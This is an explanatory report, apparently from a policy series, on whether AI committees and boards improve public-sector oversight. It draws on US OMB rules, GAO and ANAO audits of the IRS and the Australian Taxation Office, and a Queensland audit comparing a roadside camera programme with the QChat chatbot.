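# Do committees and boards improve the oversight of AI systems?

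## What are AI oversight bodies, and what would show that they work?

An AI oversight body is any standing group responsible for supervising AI systems. Government departments, companies and police forces run such groups under names such as steering committee, ethics panel and governance board. Members meet, read papers about the systems their organisation builds or buys, and give advice or make decisions.

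Supporters expect these bodies to catch errors that a project team, keen to launch, would miss, while critics see meetings, paperwork and delay. The dispute is hard to settle because most of the evidence concerns oversight activity, meaning what a body does, such as meeting, reviewing papers and recording decisions. A committee can do all of this for years without correcting an error. The public has reason to care about the oversight outcome, meaning what changes in the AI system or its effects because of oversight, such as an error being found and corrected.

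### The kinds of body

An oversight body's members, the information it receives and the decision rights it holds are a better guide to what it can do than its title. A decision right is the formal power to approve, change or stop an AI system. The table shows the usual pattern, though organisations depart from it freely.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it receives | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
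| Steering committee | Senior managers | Proposals, budgets, summaries of risk | Sets direction; approves or stops work |
| Working group | Specialists or middle managers | Tasks from a higher body, technical detail | Little that is final; it prepares policy or carries out tasks |
| Advisory panel | Mostly outside experts | Whatever questions and briefings the organisation sends | Nothing; it recommends |
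| Oversight board | Senior or outside people who do not run the system | Decisions already taken, complaints, reviews | Varies from public criticism to a power to overturn |
| Central review team | Specialist staff for whom review is the job | Each proposed system, or each one above a set level of risk | Pass, fail or conditions; in some places only advice |

The alternative to all of these is an accountable official, a named person who answers for an AI system or for an organisation's use of AI. The official receives the file on a system, including any reviewers' comments, and either accepts the risk or refuses it. This is faster, and everyone knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. But one person seldom understands privacy law, statistics and the daily work of a claims office equally well, and the official may also be under orders to launch the system by a deadline. Many organisations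 therefore appoint both an official and a committee.

### How the bodies became routine

The United States government did that by rule. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. It gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. The larger agencies, those covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, also had 60 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary had to chair the board in person, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year. By July 2024 at least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

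The administration that took office in January 2025 had a low opinion of such bodies. When OMB replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21, that April, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, who attributed the slow adoption of AI largely to "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The new memorandum still kept the boards and the chief AI officers.

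OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued as M-25-21, was still the governing policy in August 2026. It gave large agencies 90 days to convene a board and allowed them to use an existing committee. The chair must still sit at deputy-secretary level, and the chief AI officer is still vice-chair. Members must cover IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, while procurement, personnel and several other fields need a seat only "when relevant". The provision on boards no longer sets a minimum number of meetings. It tasks the board with coordinating and governing AI issues but gives it no right to decide on any particular system. A US "governance board" is therefore a steering committee in this report's terms, and each agency must work out for itself whether its board can stop anything.

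M-25-21 gives decision rights mostly to individuals. These rights apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, which is a form of ethical risk assessment, a structured check for unfairness, privacy loss, unreliability and similar harms. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs. OMB wants these officials to be at "the lowest appropriate level", well below the deputy secretary.

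The chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing but may not delegate that power. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and can also exempt small, short pilots. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed these practices.

### Counting complexity

Every large agency has boards, officers and reviewers, with further groups above them. In this report, governance complexity means the number of oversight bodies, the layers between them, and the overlap of their duties. An outsider could count all three from charters and organisation charts.

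The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance as of July 2025. Its September report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also lists ten oversight and advisory groups in the executive branch.

GAO's list shows the layers. The White House science office oversees the National Science and Technology Council, which includes a Committee on Technology and also oversees a Select Committee on AI. A Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI reports to the Committee on Technology and carries out work for the Select Committee. The Department of Commerce oversees the National AI Advisory Committee, which draws its members from universities, non-profits, civil society and industry and reports to the Executive Office of the President.

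The groups' duties also overlap. GAO describes four of the ten as advising the president directly. The science office, the Select Committee and an interagency working group all help coordinate federal AI research.

Overlapping duties don't prove waste, since two groups with the same duty may bring different knowledge to it. GAO set out to describe the groups, not to judge their performance. But the duties it describes are advising, coordinating, convening and reporting, and no group on the list has a stated power to stop an agency's AI system. A written requirement also doesn't guarantee that agencies will follow it. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies for carrying out the AI requirements then in force, and by July 2025 agencies had implemented four.

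### From existence to correction

For a body to improve oversight, it must exist, meet, learn of the system, find a fault, and be able to act, and the fault must then be corrected. A hypothetical case shows how much can go wrong in these six steps.

Suppose a benefits department receives 10,000 claims for housing support each month and uses a model to pick out claims that may contain mistakes. The model flags 1,000, and the department holds payment on each one until a caseworker has checked it. The model wrongly treats irregular income as a warning sign, so it flags half of the 800 claims from seasonal workers. Only 20 of those 400 contain a mistake, which means 380 seasonal workers with correct claims wait for their money every month. Among the other 9,200 claims, the model flags 600, of which 120 contain a mistake.

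After a department announces an AI steering committee, the committee may fail to start work because nobody appoints its members or the chair falls vacant. If it does start, it may meet once for its launch and never be scheduled again.

If the oversight body meets, it still has to learn that the benefits model exists. Its main source is the AI inventory, or register, which lists the AI systems the organisation uses or is developing. In US agencies' inventories, each entry is a use case, meaning one application of AI to one task. The benefits model may be missing because it came as part of a larger claims package and nobody thought of it as AI.

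Even a complete list of AI uses may be too long for a board to review. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate July report on generative AI, found that 11 agencies had reported 571 AI use cases in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, or about 100 per agency in the second year. A board that met twice a year, the old minimum, would have had about 50 to review at each meeting. In practice, someone below the board chooses which ones it sees.

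Which AI systems get reviewed depends largely on how they are classified. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, advised departments that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OMB presumes that AI used in employment decisions is high-impact, but officials may rebut the presumption. The personnel agency, which thought departments had been too cautious, reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the output is generally not a principal basis for the decision.

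Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer guidance but objected to this part of it. A tool that summarises and recommends candidates will strongly influence who gets the job, but under this reading it is exempt from the required testing, impact assessment and monitoring.

The objection also applies to the invented model. A caseworker checks every flagged claim, so a manager could argue in good faith that the model decides nothing, even though it determines whose payment stops in the meantime. The rules on who may make such an argument have also loosened. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could take a presumed use out of the category, after a documented risk assessment. Under M-25-21, another official can do so and notify the chief AI officer in writing, who may reverse the decision.

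Even when the model is on its agenda, the committee will miss a fault that the monthly report does not reveal. In the report, 140 of 1,000 flagged claims contained a mistake, a rate of 14 per cent, which sounds tolerable. The fault appears only when someone splits the flags by type of claimant and finds a rate of 5 per cent for seasonal workers and 20 per cent for everyone else. A working group and an ethics panel that read the same report will also miss it, as would a fourth group added to the circulation list. A fault that all reviewers miss for the same reason, usually because they rely on the same information, is called a shared blind spot.

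Suppose a caseworker makes the split and sends it to the committee. The committee's decision rights determine what happens next. If it can suspend the model, it may do so that afternoon, but if it can only advise, it writes to the director of claims, who has a savings target and a contract that charges for every change.

Correction is the last link, and it is easy to confuse with the one before because the minutes may record the matter as closed once the supplier promises a new version. Somebody has to check the flags again after the new version goes live, looking at the share of seasonal workers' claims that the model flags as well as the number of payments wrongly held. Claims from seasonal workers might halve when the harvest begins, which would cut the number of wrongly held payments from 380 to 190 even with the old model still running. The share of their claims flagged would still be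 one half, which would show that the problem had not been fixed.

The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances that each link holds, given that the earlier ones have held. If each of the six links held 90 per cent of the time, the chain would hold only about 53 per cent of the time. If one link held 10 per cent of the time, improving the others could not raise the total above 10 per cent. A new body is therefore worth having where it strengthens a weak link, and a department that already has a well-attended committee without decision rights gains little from a second one.

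The caseworker could also have gone straight to the director, who might have fixed the model within a week. Seasonal workers would then be just as well off, but the committee would have played no part in the improvement.

### What a performance audit can establish

Much of the public evidence on these bodies comes from performance audits, which are independent examinations of how well a public body carries out a task, judged against stated criteria. The *ISSAI 3000 Performance Audit Standard* (2019), issued by INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, sets out the general method. Auditors set an objective, usually as a question, and choose criteria, the benchmarks for answering it. They discuss the criteria with the audited body but make the final choice themselves. They then collect evidence, compare it with the criteria, reach a conclusion and, where appropriate,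 recommend changes.

The Australian National Audit Office requires audit criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Under its audit manual, auditors must treat a finding as material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of the report's users, chiefly Parliament.

Its conclusions come in four grades: fully effective, largely effective, partly effective and not effective. Auditors choose the grade by weighing the quality of the evidence, the risks and how far the body met its objectives, rather than by formula, according to ANAO's *Snapshot* of its 2024–25 audits. Between 2020–21 and 2024–25, 54 per cent of conclusions fell in the top two grades, so "partly effective" is a poor but common grade. Audits in 2024–25 cost $571,000 and took about 11 months on average, during which an AI model can change several times.

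What a grade means depends on the approach behind it. INTOSAI distinguishes a system-oriented audit, which examines whether management systems function properly, from a result-oriented audit, which examines whether a programme achieved its intended outputs or outcomes. (Auditors can also start from a known problem and trace its causes.)

In the benefits department, a system-oriented auditor would ask whether the committee had terms of reference, how often it met, whether the inventory listed the model and whether anyone had completed an ethical risk assessment. A result-oriented auditor would count the people with correct claims who waited for payment, before and after the committee began work. A good result on one audit doesn't imply a good result on the other. Good results on both still wouldn't show that the committee reduced the harm. For that, an auditor would need some idea of what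 would have happened without the committee, perhaps from a similar department that didn't have one.

Auditors have tended to ask about systems and implementation. The Mandarin article *Grant Hehir* reports that the Australian National Audit Office reviewed 277 of its audits from 2010–11 to February 2016 and found that it had focused more on whether agencies had implemented programmes as intended than on whether the chosen strategies had achieved their outcomes.

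ANAO's first audit of AI governance took the same approach. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) assessed whether the tax office had "effective arrangements in place to support the adoption of AI". It rated the office partly effective on each of three criteria: governance; the design, development and deployment of models; and monitoring, evaluation and reporting. The auditor-general, Caralee McLiesh, wrote in the foreword that her office was still developing the capability to test how AI tools operate in practice. The ratings therefore describe the tax office's controls over its models and don't show how many taxpayers, if any, the models had harmed.

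## What happened when one tax agency added AI committees and another suspended them?

Tax agencies receive far more returns than their staff can check, so they use AI to help choose which ones to examine. The Australian Taxation Office and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) both do this. The Australian office kept adding committees to oversee its AI between 2021 and 2024, while the IRS introduced central reviews of its AI in May 2024 and suspended them ten months later.

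In May 2024 the Australian office had 43 AI models of its own in production. According to ANAO's audit, the office used them mainly to estimate the risk that a taxpayer's claims broke the rules, or to show how tax agents affected their clients' returns. None made a final decision, but 13 triggered some action automatically. Seven of those selected cases for compliance action, so a model could bring a taxpayer under scrutiny before an official had looked at the return.

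### The Australian committees

The office already had a hierarchy of senior committees. An Executive Committee advises the commissioner, the head of the office. Committees for finance, people, risk, security and strategy support the Executive Committee. A separate Audit and Risk Committee gives the commissioner independent advice. According to the ATO's *Key committees* (2025), the tiers create "clear lines of authority" and let staff escalate problems.

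Underneath, the office built up five groups with a part in overseeing AI. (Band 1 is the junior rank of Australia's senior public servants, and Band 2 is the rank above.)

| Body | Founded | Reports to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Automation Governance Committee | June 2021 | Data and Analytics Governance Committee, from October 2024 | Oversee automation decisions and "fulfil" the AI strategy |
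| Data Ethics Review Panel | November 2021 | Data and Analytics Governance Committee, from October 2024 | Settle ethical questions that staff cannot resolve |
| Generative AI Band 1 Working Group | Meeting by September 2023 | Generative AI Band 2 Group | Review staff requests to use public AI tools |
| Generative AI Band 2 Group | November 2023, though meeting since September | Risk Committee, and from October 2024 also the Data and Analytics Governance Committee | Approve or reject those requests |
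| Data and Analytics Governance Committee | September 2024 | Strategy Committee | Decide and advise on responsible use of data and analytics |

Four of the senior committees also dealt with AI, bringing the total to nine oversight bodies. A question about a chatbot could pass through five of them before reaching the commissioner: the working group, the Band 2 group, the new data committee, the Strategy Committee and the Executive Committee.

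The tax office previously had a tenth committee, the Data and Analytics Committee, whose members included ten deputy commissioners. In October 2022 the committee endorsed the office's automation and AI strategy, two years after work on the strategy began. The office dissolved the committee that December and gave its duties to the Strategy Committee. Twenty-one months later, the office founded the Data and Analytics Governance Committee, on the grounds that its approach to data governance might otherwise stay fragmented.

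The automation committee's stated purpose included fulfilling the AI strategy, but in August 2024 the office told the auditors that the committee had no formal role in it. The strategy also had no arrangements for carrying it out. Nobody reported regularly on its progress from October 2022 to January 2024, although another committee was supposed to oversee it.

### A panel that never met and two groups that did

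The Data Ethics Review Panel meets only when someone convenes it, and by April 2024, almost two and a half years after its founding, nobody had. The panel is a last resort, so its inactivity isn't necessarily a failure, since staff may have settled their disagreements at lower levels. But staff also had little to dispute, because they mostly weren't doing the data ethics assessments that would normally bring ethical disputes about a model to light. By August 2024 the office had finished only two that covered any of the 43 models.

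At least one matter may have been worth escalating. The office uses a group of models to identify doubtful claims for work-related expenses, such as tools or uniforms, and it had included parts of them in a pilot of a new ethics assessment. In December 2023 and again in February 2024, the data ethics team asked the data science team, which was in the same division, for an update and got no response. ANAO doesn't record that anyone escalated the lack of response, and the panel had still not met two months after the second request. The assessment was only a pilot, though, and was not yet mandatory.

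Staffing probably explains part of this. The data ethics team had no dedicated staff until August 2023, so for the panel's first 21 months, the team below it did ethics work alongside other duties.

The two generative AI groups were much busier. An employee who wanted to use a public tool such as ChatGPT had to find a senior sponsor and write down the benefits and the risks to privacy, data and transparency. The working group reviewed the application, and the Band 2 group approved or rejected it. Between September 2023 and August 2024, the working group met 17 times and the Band 2 group nine times. By June 2024, the office had eight approved tools. ANAO doesn't report how many applications were rejected, so an outsider can't tell how selective the groups were. Still, they had a steady flow of applications, a written record of each and clear authority to decide.

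The two groups did less well once a tool was in use. Both had a duty to monitor breaches of the policy on these tools, but neither received reports on whether staff complied. More than 2,000 staff were using approved tools, and by December 2024 the office knew of six breaches, each reported by the person responsible. The low number may mean that staff mostly followed the policy, or that other breaches went unreported.

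The groups' authority was also limited to public generative tools. The office told the auditors that the 43 models needed technical approval from the head of the data science work and a second approval from the business area that wanted the model. An IT change board should have approved the template for these launches, but the auditors found no evidence that it did so for the 14 most recent models. A model that picked taxpayers for audit could therefore go live with approval from only the people who had built it and the people who had asked for it, while a new chatbot for drafting letters needed approval from two groups of executives.

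### Two years of minutes

The auditors also read the minutes of the four senior committees from July 2022 to June 2024. The Executive Committee discussed AI five times, always because another committee or the chief financial officer raised it. Its topics included generative AI, the AI strategy and the business community's worries. The Risk Committee also discussed AI five times. The Strategy Committee discussed the AI strategy three times and separately considered generative AI, including its use by people with "nefarious purposes". The Audit and Risk Committee covered the widest range of topics, from data policy to the internal audit programme.

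ANAO concluded that the committees had discussed AI on various occasions but that nobody had agreed what information they should receive or when. The topics in the auditors' summary are general, and none concerns how well a particular model worked or whom it selected. The summary may have left such discussions out, but the committees would have had trouble holding them anyway, because the office had no regular monitoring reports on its models.

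One of the risks the Risk Committee oversees is the misuse of data and analytics, which the office rated above the level it was willing to tolerate. The risk register listed 17 controls against this risk, but only one dealt directly with AI. This was an ethics assessment of models, which was still being piloted, and the office recorded that it had too little evidence to tell whether the control worked. By August 2024 these assessments covered two of the 43 models, so the committee could not learn anything about the other 41 from the register entry.

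### What happened to the 43 models

In August 2024, 32 of the 43 models (74 per cent) had no completed data ethics assessment, the office's main form of ethical risk assessment. This is the audit's best-known figure, and it needs careful interpretation.

The office has required an assessment for new or significantly changed work since January 2022, and 21 of the models were older than that. Of the 22 newer models, ten had an assessment and 12 did not. The office judged that two of the older models had changed significantly, and neither had an assessment. By that reading, 14 of the 24 required assessments (58 per cent) were missing. ANAO thought this reading too narrow, because under the office's guidance, updates to a model or its data are significant changes. If all 21 older models had changed in this way, 74 per cent of the required assessments would be missing.

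Ten of the 11 assessed models belonged to a single project, and their only assessment was a short threshold form. After completing it, the office decided that the project didn't need the full impact assessment.

The office also lacked a full AI inventory. Its list of the 43 models gave their names, groupings and run times but left out their purpose, their data and the results of any risk assessment. In September 2024 the office told the auditors that it had no uses of AI beyond those it had disclosed. The next month it told a parliamentary committee that it had used AI to process 36 million documents, in work that began in 2016. In January 2025 it told the auditors about commercial software, still in use, that contains AI for extracting intelligence from large volumes of data. These inconsistencies don't necessarily imply bad faith, because the office had no full inventory to check.

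ANAO looked most closely at the 14 models that the office had launched between July 2023 and May 2024. The office had developed technical performance measures for one of them. It showed no evidence of tracking any model's effect on revenue, staff time or risk, and it wasn't continuously checking the models for fairness. The office explained that ten were unsupervised models, which look for patterns without labelled examples of right answers and are hard to score. All 14 had also been running for less than a year. Those are reasonable excuses for a lack of trend data, but they don't explain why the office couldn't show that it had assessed the models for bias while building them.

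The evidence closest to outcomes is more favourable. In July 2024 the office reported that staff had adjusted at least one claim in 97.86 per cent of the closed cases chosen by one of its work-expenses models, and in 99.60 per cent of those chosen by a second model. The regular reports left out how often staff had found errors before the office used the models, so they can't show an improvement. They also can't show how many bad claims the models missed. The office had also looked into why audits of these claims fell disproportionately on men, and had concluded that men claim larger deductions and that the model wasn't inherently biased. ANAO's account of that check mentions no committee.

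Of the six links between a committee's existence and a corrected fault, learning about the system failed most clearly. The senior committees met, but with few assessments, no full inventory and no regular monitoring, they had almost nothing to read about any one model and little chance of finding a fault in it. Decision rights were also weak. ANAO describes no committee with the power to stop any of the 43 models. The data science branch, which builds the models, also decides when to retire them, and the office had set no performance level below which a model had to be retired.

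The office had known about weaknesses in its AI governance for some time, so another group to point them out would have added little. Its internal auditors reported gaps in March 2022, though the office couldn't find their advice when ANAO asked for it. The executive started a review of AI governance but closed it unfinished in November 2022. In April 2024 an internal paper concluded that the arrangements for AI had larger gaps than those for data, analytics or automation. In September 2024 the office told ANAO that other priorities and limited resources had slowed its work on the gaps.

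### What the Australian office has changed

ANAO lists ten improvements that it observed during the audit, including an AI governance team, the new data committee, guidance on reviewing models before launch and, in December 2024, a completed data ethics assessment for the work-expenses models. ANAO doesn't know whether the audit prompted these steps, and it didn't verify that the office had carried them out properly. The improvements therefore don't establish that an outside auditor with a deadline achieved what nine internal bodies had not.

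The ATO (2025) agreed to all seven of ANAO's recommendations on the day it welcomed the report. Progress since then is hard to judge from outside. The office first expected to finish an AI policy in 2024, then moved the date to December 2025. In its transparency statement of February 2026, the ATO promised to release a standalone policy "soon". ANU Cybernetics' *ATO AI transparency statement*, a page that tracks changes to the document, shows that the promise was still there after a revision recorded on 1 May. Yet Andrew Watson's *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit* (2026) in April describes an AI policy with mandatory human oversight as if it were already in force. Watson is the office's chief data officer, the post it designated as its accountable official for AI in November 2024.

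That choice gives outsiders someone to ask, but it also concentrates many responsibilities in one post. Watson's division builds most of the models and houses the data ethics team. Its head is also responsible for the data ethics framework and the office's two main AI-related risks. An accountable official who runs the work has the knowledge and authority to fix a fault quickly, but less reason than an outsider to look for one.

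Watson told the summit that staff across the organisation had begun to generate AI ideas after the office gave them wide access to Microsoft's Copilot tools in 2025. The executive responded by choosing seven priority use cases, partly so that the office would learn to halt projects that don't deliver value. This was the most concrete decision since the audit. The executive used real authority over where to invest, but its decision left open who checks the models already running.

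The ATO has made some progress on disclosure. Its published uses of AI now include AI-enabled analysis for intelligence gathering, a kind of use it had left out of its earlier answers to the auditors. But neither the statement nor Watson's speech gives a new figure for how many models have completed ethics assessments, which would be the simplest way to show that the main failing had been fixed.

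The ATO (2026) plans to keep strengthening its committee system, according to its July corporate plan. The Australian government has also created an AI Review Committee for all its agencies, and techpartner.news' *Australian government establishes committee to oversee agency AI use* lists Watson as a member. The committee will advise on new uses that remain high-risk after an agency's own safeguards, and on serious incidents once the agency has finished its own response. Its advice is non-binding, as GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* reports, and agencies remain responsible for their own systems. The committee depends on agencies to recognise which uses are high-risk, but in July 2024 the ATO had no defined process for rating the risk of its models.

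### How the IRS reviewed AI in 2024

The American agency, the IRS, listed 126 active AI use cases in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO's March 2026 report. It was still developing 77 of them. Most of the 126 were intended to make internal work more efficient or to detect fraud and unpaid tax. The total isn't comparable with Australia's 43 models, because a single IRS use case can contain several models.

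The IRS's policy of May 2024 sent each new use case through these steps:

1. A business unit, such as the one that deals with small businesses, decided to build or buy the AI and committed money and staff to it. Each unit had its own procedure for this.
2. The unit entered the use case in the AI inventory and documented it. A new AI governance team explained the rules and checked the entries.
3. The AI Assurance Team, a group of specialists from several units, read the documents, which could include assessments of privacy, security and bias. It decided whether the system affected people's rights or safety and recommended whether it was ready for use.
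4. If rights or safety were at stake, the Data and Analytics Strategic Integration Board, made up of experts from across the agency, reviewed the system again before it went into operation.

As designed, this process was much stronger than anything the Australian office had for its models, because specialists from outside the project reviewed a file on every use case before launch.

The IRS's review arrangement lasted less than ten months. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the executive order behind the federal rules, and in March the IRS issued a new interim policy that suspended the roles of both the Assurance Team and the board. OMB didn't issue its replacement rules until April, so the IRS suspended its reviews before it knew what would replace them. After the suspension, each business unit was responsible for overseeing its own AI and approved it for use, while the governance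 team kept the inventory.

In February 2026, after receiving GAO's draft report for comment, the IRS brought back part of the process. A team of tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers now reviews use cases that the agency has designated high-impact and confirms that their owners have completed the required risk practices. Unlike the 2024 team, which read every file and applied the risk label itself, the new team sees a use case only after the agency has labeled it high-impact.

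### Six tools for reading paper forms

In the June 2025 inventory, GAO found at least six use cases that extracted data from tax forms submitted on paper. Five business units were running them, with different vendors. Two more use cases, also from different vendors, helped programmers modernise old code. Two units had each built AI to find possible audit issues in the same tax form. Officials responsible for one of these said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other sooner.

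Having several similar tools isn't always wasteful, because paper forms differ and an agency may want to try more than one product before choosing one. GAO accepts that some overlap can be justified, and it doesn't estimate what these examples cost. But nobody had been in a position to choose the overlap deliberately. By September 2025, the IRS had retired two of the six form-reading projects and both of the code tools, after the Treasury paused and reassessed the agency's modernisation work.

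The 2024 reviews couldn't have caught the duplication, because nobody checked the inventory for similar use cases when a new one was proposed. The reviews also came too late, since the business unit had already committed its money by the time a file reached the Assurance Team. The policy made the Strategic Integration Board responsible for overseeing the whole collection of AI projects but never specified what that involved, and in practice the board reviewed high-risk systems one at a time. Software that reads paper forms doesn't obviously threaten anyone's rights or safety, so the board may never have seen most of these projects.

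Reviewers also couldn't examine AI tools that the inventory left out. The IRS's Criminal Investigation unit had several AI tools for gathering online information to build criminal cases. None was in the June 2025 inventory, even though federal guidance presumes that several kinds of law-enforcement AI are high-impact. The inventory also initially omitted the AI that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, including biometric checks. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. About 80 per cent of the use cases in the inventory involved contractors, but as of May 2025 the procurement office had not searched its existing contracts for other uses of AI.

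The existing entries were also unreliable. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of them, and more than a quarter of use cases had no stated benefit. While the central reviews were running in autumn 2024, the IRS was scheduling them using deployment dates from the inventory, some of which were wrong. GAO pointed this out, and the agency corrected the dates in time to meet its deadline.

The governance team, which might have cleaned up the inventory, then lost more than three-quarters of its staff, counting contractors, between January and May 2025. Early that year it stopped its quality reviews, which required long conversations with each system's owners, because it no longer had enough people. It began to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, reasoning that a partial entry was better than none. The team's parent research unit lost 63 people who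 had worked on AI.

### Why the suspension is a poor experiment

The IRS suspended its central AI reviews in March 2025. Comparing its AI before and after the suspension gives neither supporters nor critics of committees much evidence of what the reviews were worth.

The overlap among projects arose under both policies, and some of it is older than either. The IRS initiated 84 of its 126 use cases between June 2022 and June 2025, and the central reviews operated for less than ten months of that period. The small-business unit started one of the two tools for the same tax form before the agency had an AI inventory. The reviews never included a check for similar projects, so suspending them could not have removed that check. GAO argues that the suspension fragmented oversight further by leaving it to each unit. That plausibly describes who was responsible, but GAO doesn't show that duplication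 rose afterwards.

The staff cuts came in the same months as the suspension of the reviews. If the inventory got worse in 2025, the departure of most of the people who maintained it explains the decline at least as well as the end of the reviews does. The cuts also reduced the amount of AI that needed oversight. For instance, the chief technology officer's team lost half its staff and paused or dropped its support for ten of the 11 use cases it had been working on. GAO's report includes no similar agency that lost staff but kept its reviews, or the reverse, so it can't be used to separate the two effects.

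GAO was also asking different questions: how the IRS used AI, whether its inventory was accurate and whether it managed its AI investments strategically. GAO doesn't report how many systems the Assurance Team or the board sent back, what faults they found or how many systems went live without review after March 2025. One of the fraud tools automatically pauses a refund when a return may involve identity theft, and an employee then decides whether to release the money. Central reviewers might have asked how many honest taxpayers this delays, and for how long. GAO's report has no figures on these delays, so it doesn't show whether the 2024 reviews prevented any serious errors.

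### Idle bodies and a gap between reviews

The two agencies had nearly opposite faults. In Australia, most of the bodies did nothing about the models that scored taxpayers, either because nobody brought them a case or because they discussed AI only in general terms. At the IRS, reviewers had cases, files and a clear place in the process, but each looked at one system at a time, and no one was responsible for the systems as a whole.

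These faults need different fixes. The new Australian data committee might end the confusion over who does what, because three of the older groups report to it. The data ethics team already kept a register of the assessments that staff had started or finished, but as of July 2024 it didn't check whether they had completed the ones the rules required. For oversight to improve, someone has to compare that register with the full list of models each month and report any missing assessments to whoever can delay a launch, which could be a committee or the accountable official.

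For the IRS, GAO suggested two possible remedies. The agency could make a single central group responsible for spotting overlap, perhaps one of those that had conducted the 2024 reviews or the governance team. Or it could require business units to look for similar projects before starting a new one. Units could already search the inventory if they wished, but the policy didn't oblige them to. The second remedy needs no new body and acts before any money is spent, though it works only if the inventory is complete. (When another body costs more than it adds is a wider question, which a later section takes up.)

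Both agencies also relied on a small team below the committees to prepare what the committees would read. Australia's data ethics team had no dedicated staff in its early years, and the IRS's governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff. GAO acknowledges that better coordination would mean more work for the short-staffed IRS, but argues that early checks could save time and money later. However, the governance team was already struggling to keep up with new AI proposals from the business units.

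The two audits made 15 recommendations, none of them for a new committee. ANAO told the Australian office to define who was accountable for each model, finish the missing ethics assessments and monitor whether staff followed the ethics framework. GAO told the IRS to plan for the AI skills it lacked, check its inventory entries, find the AI in its existing contracts and make its business units coordinate. Both tax agencies agreed to all the recommendations.

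## Was Queensland's AI camera programme, with three kinds of committee, better overseen than its chatbot with none?

The Australian and American tax offices work under different laws, with different staff and software, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of their committees. Queensland allows a closer comparison because its Department of Transport and Main Roads uses two AI systems under a single state policy, and only one of them has its own committees.

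The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), a performance audit tabled in the state parliament that September, covered both the camera programme and the chatbot, QChat. Roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles, and image-recognition software picks out drivers who seem to be holding a phone and people who seem not to be wearing a seatbelt. An oversight board, executive committees and working groups supervise the programme. State employees use QChat to draft letters, summarise documents and generate ideas. The transport department had not set up a body to supervise the chatbot's use.

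### One policy, two systems

Three organisations run the cameras, according to the *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024) that the consultancy IIS Partners wrote for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads. An outside vendor provides the cameras and the AI. The transport department manages the vendor and applies demerit points, which can lead to drivers losing their licences. The Queensland Revenue Office, part of the state treasury, decides who gets a fine. Warning letters went out from July 2021 and fines from that November.

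The Department of Customer Services, Open Data and Small and Family Business launched QChat, the newer of the two systems, in February 2024 and still maintains it. By June 2025, QChat had 18,950 active users across the government, including 3,020 in the transport department.

The customer services department also wrote the state's AI policy, which took effect in September 2024. The policy tells departments to follow an international standard on AI governance, which includes setting up an oversight body, and to carry out an ethical risk assessment of each AI system. The table shows how the two systems compared a year later. (The cameras' training entry and the years of their privacy assessments come from IIS Partners, and the rest from the auditors.)

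| | Phone and seatbelt cameras | QChat in the transport department |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Oversight board, executive committees, working groups | None |
| Risk owners | Named, with plans for reducing each risk | No risk management process |
| Monitoring | Weekly accuracy checks, quarterly meetings with the vendor | A usage dashboard that nobody used for monitoring |
| Human review | At least three people before a fine | Each user judges the answers |
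| Accuracy targets | In the vendor's contract | None reported |
| Training | Part of induction for the unit that reviews images, though due for an update | A course from 2024 that few staff took |
| Partial assessments | Privacy, in 2022 and 2024 | Information security, in August 2024 |
| Full ethical risk assessment | Not done | Not done |

The camera programme was better overseen in most respects, but other organisations did supply safeguards for QChat. Microsoft, whose service QChat runs on, builds in filters against harmful content. The customer services department adds its own safety instructions, tests the system regularly and reads users' feedback. These measures help QChat refuse requests for instructions on making a weapon, for example. They are less reliable at stopping an employee from accidentally pasting a citizen's confidential details into the chat.

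The transport department could have given QChat its own instructions, such as up-to-date facts about the department, but it had written none. The security assessment of August 2024 had recommended an AI policy, staff training and a procedure for privacy breaches, but a year later the department had still not put all of the recommended controls in place. A committee might have made sure these tasks were done, but so might one accountable official with a few hours a week, since none of them needs a vote.

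It is unclear whether the neglect did any harm, because the Queensland Audit Office did not report how many times QChat was used inappropriately. The customer services department logged content safety data but had not shared it with the departments whose staff used the chatbot.

### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

The evidence on the cameras is much better, because the auditors followed a year of photographs from the roadside to the fine.

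| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | |
| Reviewed by a person at the vendor | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by two people at the revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines | 114,000 | 83% |

The shares are approximate because the AI may assess the same photograph more than once, for phones and for seatbelts, and because the fines include some that the revenue office later withdrew.

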